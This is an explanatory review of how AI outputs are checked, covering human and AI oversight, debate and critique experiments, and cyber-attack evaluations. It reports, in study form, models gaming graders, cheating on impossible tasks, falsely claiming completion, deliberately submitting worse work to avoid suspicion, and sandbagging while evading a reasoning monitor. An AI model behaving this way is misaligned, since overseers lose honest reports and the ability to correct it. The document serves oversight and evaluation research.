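In the second row, the share of problems that the model seems unable to solve rises from 5% to 14.5%. A developer might then try to improve the generator, although most of these problems need only a better key.

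The third row is calculated for 100 samples per problem. The model occasionally makes the same mistake as the expert, so at least one sample almost always matches the key and the problem counts as covered. But the selector returns the true answer and gets no credit. The measured selection gap is almost three times the real one, and a worse selector that chose the expert's mistake would score higher.

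Errors in the answer key can also make judges seem to miss many more of a strong author's errors than they do. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 98% of them correctly, and the key is wrong on 40. If the model never repeats the key's errors, about 59 of its answers will be marked wrong, though 39 of them are right. A perfect judge would accept those 39 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 66%.

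Correcting an answer key can also introduce bias. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This can reveal right answers marked wrong, but it will miss errors that the model shares with the key, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Chandra and colleagues also describe rechecking answers that had been marked wrong. Their answers are numerical, so an accidental match is unlikely. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an agent's answer could still contain the same mistake as the key.

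### What makes human checking reliable

None of these studies varied time, expertise and the other conditions separately, so the relative importance of these conditions is uncertain, but the results suggest when each one matters.

More time helps evaluators who would otherwise skip part of the work. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. But extra effort may not make up for more misleading output. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they made more errors.

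Expertise has to match the task. McAleese and colleagues thought their contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews than the AI, and secondarily because they did not know the relevant software libraries. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, so general competence was not enough. The errors in the physics answer key show that even a leading specialist can be wrong about her own problem. She is more likely to notice the error if she can compare her result with one somebody else obtained independently.

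An evaluator who can run or recompute the work gets evidence that does not depend on how convincing the work looks. The physicists could settle disagreements with the AI by redoing a calculation. Running a program is less conclusive because the result depends on the tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five. The evaluator therefore needs tests that the model has not learned to pass.

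The way a model is trained can undermine all of these safeguards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for scoring well on an imitation of human judgment, its wrong answers misled people far less often. An evaluator's error rate on one model's work may therefore greatly understate her error rate on the work of a model trained on her approval. Picking the most convincing of many samples can have a similar effect without any training.

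A supervisor without an answer key can still estimate how often her reviewers accept flawed work by giving them work with known flaws mixed in. Saunders and colleagues did something similar with misleading summaries, and McAleese and colleagues with inserted bugs. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those flaws resemble the model's own, and the errors that nobody has noticed yet are the hardest to imitate.

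## Arguments about oversight: is checking easier than producing?

Supervisors often need to check work that nobody has an answer key for. Plans for doing this rest partly on the general argument that recognizing good work is easier than producing it.

### The argument that checking is easier

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

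Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, applies the idea much more widely. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. Leike, then at OpenAI, grants some exceptions. For example, encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But he claims that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He had already given the principle as a reason for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. If good alignment ideas were no easier to recognize than to think of, he argues, a researcher with one could not convince anybody else.

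Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, argues that checking work is easier than producing it in several fields. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains known phenomena, which is much easier than inventing the theory. Someone who can run a program, question its author and read its tests can judge it with less effort than it would take to write it. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that he could not have had himself. Christiano thinks the same is true of philosophy and alignment research, though he says the evidence there is less objective. In his clearest examples, the checker can use something besides the work itself, such as experimental data or a running program.

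Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns the idea into a prediction about AI progress. According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
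- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he acknowledges, researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to check. Few popular benchmarks measure hard-to-check work, so benchmark results can't show how slowly AI improves at it.

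Wei does not think checking is always easier than producing. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing, for example, an answer key or a good set of tests, but a supervisor of new research usually can't write an answer key in advance.

### The argument that it is not

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the analogy with NP is circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is no evidence about other problems. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

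A reader of the post suggested a more practical example. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers. But nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two primes.

Christiano replied that a supervisor does not have to judge every possible piece of work. If she can't tell whether a program will stop, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. If she can't tell whether a number is the product of two primes, she can ask for the primes. This policy rejects some correct work, but she can make up for that by drawing more samples.

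The policy works only if the model can produce a version that she can check. Prover-verifier games, described in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), are meant to train a capable model to write solutions that a weaker but trusted model can verify. Restricting the form of the work can help too. Many websites let users write in a simple formatting language but not in HTML, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless.

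A deeper problem is that authors choose what to produce, while checkers must assess whatever they receive. A programmer can write secure code by using only techniques she understands. Someone reviewing another person's code may encounter unfamiliar techniques, and she has to rule out every possible attack to certify that the code is secure. Wentworth adds that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

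Christiano answered that the supervisor can have other AI systems look for problems. A security hole may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs that conceal malicious behavior, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth responded that people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that are hard to recognize, so not having seen many is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano countered that researchers can look for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and that an attacker can prove a security hole exists by exploiting it.

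Both positions can be right because they concern different verdicts. One working attack proves that a program is insecure, but no similar piece of evidence proves that it is secure. A supervisor can check a bug that an AI reviewer finds, but if the reviewer reports none, she has to trust that it would have found any that existed. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people who had a model's critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

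Even honest work can contain errors that experts overlook. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the flaw.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that checking an answer is easier than producing it, that checking is easy, and that checking stays reliable when the system producing the answers is optimized to pass the check.

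Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. If a safety argument takes 10,000 hours to write and 1,000 to check, a supervisor with 100 hours can't check it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that much of his disagreement with Christiano stems from different views on how easy verification is. He thinks delegated alignment work would often be bad in ways that are not obvious. One reader objected that Christiano's side claims only that verification is easier than generation.

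Wentworth replied in the post's discussion that his argument does not require most properties to be hard to check. One is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot verify it. This is a good argument against relying on AI to certify a dangerous system, but it does not show that AI can't safely do other parts of the work.

To see why optimization matters separately, suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. An author who picks one of these documents at random has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of picking one that works. Christiano objects that this kind of argument applies equally to human authors, whose proposals sometimes do work. People usually try to be right rather than choosing at random among documents that look good, and this helps the reviewer even if she can't detect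 every error. Leike's point about researchers convincing one another has the same limitation, since it concerns authors who mostly want to be right.

The question is then whether training produces models that try to be right or models that try to win approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. When the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer intends. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

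They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
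| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to favor the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did, though the trend varied in strength. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift in behavior toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

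This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, although the o3 versions come from a single run. It does not measure how many more wrong answers a supervisor would accept. But a model that is responsive to its grader has an incentive to look for errors the grader will miss. The researchers cite an incident in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

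Checking can also become less reliable without any such motive. Picking the top-scoring answer favors answers that the score overrates by mistake, and people more often miss wrong answers from models trained for approval. More capable authors may also be more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges heard an AI model argue for one answer. With stronger models, the judges agreed more often and were less accurate.

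### How oversight methods try to improve selection

Scalable oversight methods try either to improve the supervisor's check or to reduce how much depends on it.

#### Critique

The studies of human evaluators showed that a model's critiques can help people find flaws. But critiques reduce false acceptances only if the model finds and reports the serious flaws and the supervisor can confirm them.

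A critique can lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore built datasets in which experts identified the actual errors in flawed solutions. In one test, a model has to explain what is wrong with an argument that correctly calls a program right or wrong but misidentifies the errors. A supervisor who relied on such arguments would get the right verdicts here, but would have little reason to expect the same on harder problems.

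#### Debate

In debate, two models argue about an answer in front of a judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge may not have to check the whole argument. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, a full check would cover a million basic claims. But a debater who knows where the error is can point to one claim at each level, and the judge has to settle only the last one.

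Debate works if an honest debater can find and explain the error in an argument, and if the judge can correctly decide the last claim in dispute. It fails when an argument is so complicated that neither debater can locate the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and theorists have proposed forms of debate meant to reduce it.

#### Decomposition

A supervisor can judge a large task by breaking it into smaller ones, judging each and combining the results. Leike describes a version in which people first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate unaided. They then use it to help evaluate harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat.

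Dividing a task helps oversight only if the smaller tasks are easier to judge and errors don't accumulate. If a conclusion needs 100 correct judgments, and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. Some tasks also require an understanding that no single piece provides. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory research, however finely the task is divided.

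*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a related method in which specialists rule out wrong answers in their own fields, because no single expert could verify the whole answer. The method requires a set of possible answers that can be divided by field.

#### Training on easier tasks

Developers can train a model on tasks that people can judge and hope that it behaves just as well on harder ones. Carlsmith suggests testing this in stages. If developers can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that training on levels 1 and 2 would work for level 3.

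This assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2. It also assumes that the model does not behave differently when it recognizes that nobody can check its work. Leike names such a change in behavior as a danger.

Developers may not yet rely much on scalable oversight protocols. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

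### Experiments on debate and critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved a programming-contest problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the two exchanged arguments. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

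The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the author defends its own answer and nobody replies. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Author solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
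| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its false rejection rate barely changed. Many of the answers the judge accepts may still be wrong. If the false acceptance rate fell from 40% to 32%, for instance, the odds that an accepted answer is correct would rise by only a quarter.

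Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had the critic's argument. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

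The same experiment also tests critique. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response, the judge's performance did not measurably change. A single critique thus gave almost all of the benefit with less computation. Rebuttals might matter more if the models had been trained to win debates, which the researchers did not test.

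Debate has also done better than consultancy in two other studies with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. When a consultant argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, so one-sided advice sometimes led them to abandon correct beliefs.

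In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started about 10 points lower than the consultancy group. It finished about 9 points higher. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance.

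None of these results shows that debate stays reliable when models train against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate can help in training where an AI judge supplies the reward. It also cites an earlier project in which training on debates made answers more accurate but taught models to exploit the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its overseer.

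### Automated alignment research

Some researchers hope to have AI systems do much of the work of aligning their successors. Whether this is safe depends on how well people can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a measured quantity improved.
- In "normal science", they use experiments, predictions and mathematics.
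- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people mostly have to think about whether the argument is right.

He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating such work. They have a much worse record with conceptual research. He proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

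Some empirical work of this kind already succeeds. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, that benchmarks could measure. The best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test of behavior over long conversations. These tests matter because an agent can improve a benchmark score without fixing the underlying problem. But the agents were working toward measures that people had chosen.

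One objection to Carlsmith is that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. For example, two ways of measuring how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal might give about 1 and 10 milliseconds, and repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. The explanation could be that one method instead measures how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Carlsmith replies that this is still normal science by his definition, because people could test the explanation once somebody proposed it. But the supervisor then depends on somebody proposing it. As with bugs, she can check an idea that an AI system says was missed, but not its assurance that nothing was missed.

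Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. The risk comes from what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Empirical alignment research is full of such decisions, so it may not separate from conceptual research as cleanly as Carlsmith's plan requires.

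On these tasks, a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent building a test for another model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review.

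Models already misreport their work on some hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed its task in 29% of samples. Researchers could detect these cases because they knew what the models had done.

#### Combining evidence

Even if every study is sound, a supervisor can draw the wrong conclusion by treating related studies as independent. Suppose each of ten studies will come out favorably if a new model is safe, but only a third of the time if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, ten favorable results multiply the odds that the model is safe by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

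Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every study comes out favorably whether or not the model is safe. A dangerous model then has slightly more than a 10% chance of getting ten favorable results, so those results multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about 10. If the supervisor initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or dangerous, she should think the chance that it is dangerous is about 9%, not one in 59,000. More studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this.

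Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and decomposition do not yet solve this problem, because they combine smaller judgments without properly accounting for what those judgments have in common. Scientists in other fields can often correct such mistakes later, when predictions fail. In AI oversight, such a mistake could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

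They suggest testing oversight methods on work that specialists can judge but the supervisors in the experiment cannot. Researchers could also use completed projects whose results a model has not seen. Both approaches would provide known answers to check the supervisors' judgments against, but neither would show how well people supervise work that no human can judge. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet truly superhuman.

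### What a supervisor can delegate

When selection is the limit, a supervisor should decide what to delegate by how reliable her check is, and not just by how capable the model is. Using the earlier notation, where p is the chance that an answer is correct and t and f are her true and false acceptance rates, acting on an accepted answer is worthwhile on average if

p/(1−p) × t/f > harm from a wrong answer / benefit from a right one

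Suppose a model is right half the time and a reviewer accepts 90% of its correct answers. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, even a poor check is enough for the accepted answers to do more good than harm overall. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm, the reviewer must accept fewer than 0.9% of wrong answers.

She can therefore delegate work that comes with strong evidence that it is correct, such as a formal proof of a statement she understands. She can also delegate the search for flaws in other work, since she can confirm each reported flaw before acting on it, provided she does not treat a report of no flaws as a guarantee. She can reasonably delegate drafts, ideas for experiments and other work where mistakes do little harm and can be undone, even if her check is weak.

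She should not hand over the final judgment that a dangerous system is safe, or the decision about what evidence would count. A wrong answer could do enormous harm, and she has no good way to measure f for such judgments. An AI system's argument that a new model is safe can still be useful, because it may suggest experiments and objections that she can check.

If developers train a model on her approval, she needs to measure f again on the new model's work, using a check that wasn't used in the training.

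## Security evaluations: what repeated attempts can reach

An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, and can often try again if it fails. The attacker's chance of success is therefore close to coverage.

To measure what a model could do for such an attacker, evaluators build tests with an equally clear result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's abilities and risks, includes results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws. To pass a task, the model has to retrieve a newly generated secret from the system under attack. The model has almost no chance of guessing it, so lucky guesses don't inflate coverage as they do on multiple-choice questions.

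Even here, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. In ExploitGym, an AI judge also confirms that the model used the flaw the task was about. This makes sense for measuring a particular skill, but an attacker who gets in through a different flaw has still succeeded. ExploitBench, a similar benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra full credit when it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI warns that such memories may have inflated the model's 100% score.

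### Why coverage can be too high or too low

Coverage assumes perfect selection, so it overstates what attackers can do when they can't always tell which attempt worked, for example when they lack the expertise to check a set of instructions.

But an attacker doesn't have to use the evaluator's setup. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because further training, longer attempts or better software around the model could bring out more capability.

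An attacker can also build on earlier work, while the coverage formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its work to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

Repeated sampling also can't reveal an ability that a model deliberately hides. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions the model had missed on purpose. The test doesn't show that the model would do this without instructions. If the model did, drawing more samples would not help, because all of its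 failures would have the same cause.

### What a run of failures can rule out

A model that fails every attempt in a small test may still succeed for someone who makes more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. An evaluator who sees 100 failures therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate just under 3%. At a 3% rate, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is less than one in ten trillion.

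After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate that a standard 95% confidence limit allows is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

At exactly this rate, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. So even after a hundred failures, the next hundred attempts could still be likely to include a success.

This limit is the worst case that fits the data, and the task may be impossible for the model. The probability of a later success depends on what the evaluator believed before testing. If she initially thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after 100 failures she should put the probability of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at 91%. If she had good reason to think the task impossible, she should give a much lower figure.

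Ruling out low success rates is expensive. It takes about 3,000 failures to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. At $10 an attempt, that would cost $30,000 for a single task.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and describes the model's success rate at such work as near zero. But if "several hundred" means 300, another 1,000 attempts at the same rate would have about a 99.9% chance of producing at least one working attack. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

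Small samples are more informative when the model keeps succeeding. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). By the same 95% standard, this result rules out a success rate below about 78%, so an attacker in that setting would rarely need more than two attempts.

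The test was easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

### Expected cost per success

An attacker who can retry cares less about the success rate than about what a success will cost him. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes reporting

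expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

If each run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c/p. Irregular gives two examples from its tests of a leading model. The last row below adds the budget an attacker would need for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming that runs are independent and each costs the average amount.

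| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Budget for a 95% chance | about $670 | about $2,850 |

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, because many criminals can afford these sums. The network challenge has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much per success, partly because Irregular allowed each run up to 1,000 steps instead of 100.

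Failed runs account for about 99% of the expected cost in both examples. Successful runs are cheaper because the model stops when it reaches its goal, while failed runs can continue to the limit. An attacker who could recognize hopeless runs early would spend much less.

These costs can be very uncertain when successes are rare. A success rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

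Irregular also recommends that evaluators report how much they spent on a task that no run solved. It thinks a complete lack of success probably reflects a real limit on the model's ability, but notes that giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000. By the 3/n rule, if many independent runs cost S dollars in total and all fail, the expected cost per success is probably at least S/3. Spending $10,000 without success therefore suggests an expected cost of at least about $3,300 per success, while spending $2 suggests at least about 67 cents.

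Changes in price can matter as much as changes in ability. If a new model is no more capable than the last but 100 times cheaper to run, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success was about a third of its predecessor's, assuming the same price per token. Attackers' costs also differ from evaluators', because a skilled group may have better tools and a beginner may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's setup.

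### When an attacker cannot keep trying

Cost per success is most relevant to attackers who try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is a poor guide to attacks on a single well-defended target, where, as Irregular points out, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to close the route the attacker was using, or have legal and political consequences.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the attacker's access for good. If he keeps trying until he succeeds or loses access, then

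chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1−p)d)

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% | 100% | 63% | 15% | 3% |
| 4.16% | 100% | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

The formula matches the one for the ceiling set by false acceptances, except that detection replaces the false acceptance rate and every correct answer is accepted. Here too, unlimited attempts don't guarantee success.

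If each failure carries a 10% chance of losing access, an attacker who succeeds on half of attempts is six times as likely to get in as one who succeeds on 1.7% of them. Without that risk, both eventually get in. The average success rate on a single attempt is therefore more useful than coverage for judging the danger to a closely watched target.

Evaluations without defenders can't measure d. One set of Irregular's tests in the GPT-6 Astra card hints that avoiding detection is harder for the model than attacking. The model succeeded 100% of the time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion.

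### Longer attempts and more attempts

An attacker can spend more by making more attempts or by letting each one run longer. Evaluators limit the length of each attempt to control costs, often by capping the model's tokens or turns. If the cap is too low, the attempt may end while the model is still making progress.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work so the models could keep track of more of it.

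Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and models released in November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older ones did. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a test with a much smaller budget could miss abilities that an attacker could easily afford to use.

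Many short attempts can't always replace one long attempt. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. With the same 50 million tokens, an attacker could make 25 short attempts. Whether that would work better than one long attempt depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks.

| What the 5% means | 25 short attempts | One long attempt |
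| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task has a 5% chance per short attempt | 72% | 30% |
| 5% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do | 5% | 30% |

In the first case, failures are mostly bad luck, so starting again helps. In the second, most tasks need more work than fits into a short attempt. Real tasks fall between the two, which is also why coverage across a benchmark often follows a power law.

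The tasks solved only with larger budgets suggest that the length of an attempt sometimes matters in itself. But AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so repeated short attempts might have solved some of these tasks too.

As the budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success first falls and then rises. It is high at small budgets because the model rarely finishes. It rises again at large budgets because more of the spending goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and suggest using the budget where the cost per success is lowest, to avoid overstating it.

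The study covers only cyber tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest success on some software engineering tasks may not keep rising with larger budgets.

### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer that releases a model faces a wider problem than repeated attempts at one task. People will send the model billions of different queries, and a few of these may be far more likely than the rest to produce something dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast this risk from a much smaller test.

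1. For each test query, they estimate its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a p of one in 1,000.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
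4. They extend the line to estimate the score of the top query in 10,000 or 100,000.

A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

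A developer who drew one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But she could predict from the trend in the probabilities that 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the behavior about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

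Across a wider range of test sizes and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Fitting a line to only ten points makes the forecasts sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

The direction of an error matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

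These tests measured whether certain words appeared, not whether the instructions were correct. In most of them, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because this takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers but counted an answer as useful if it contained a keyword. An answer can contain the keyword and still be useless, or be correct without it. The forecasts are therefore better evidence about the way rare outputs become more common with scale than about how much usable help an attacker would get.

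The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive after release. Attackers who learn from the model's refusals will write different queries, and so may ordinary users who find new uses for it.

A developer can face a high overall risk even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99%.

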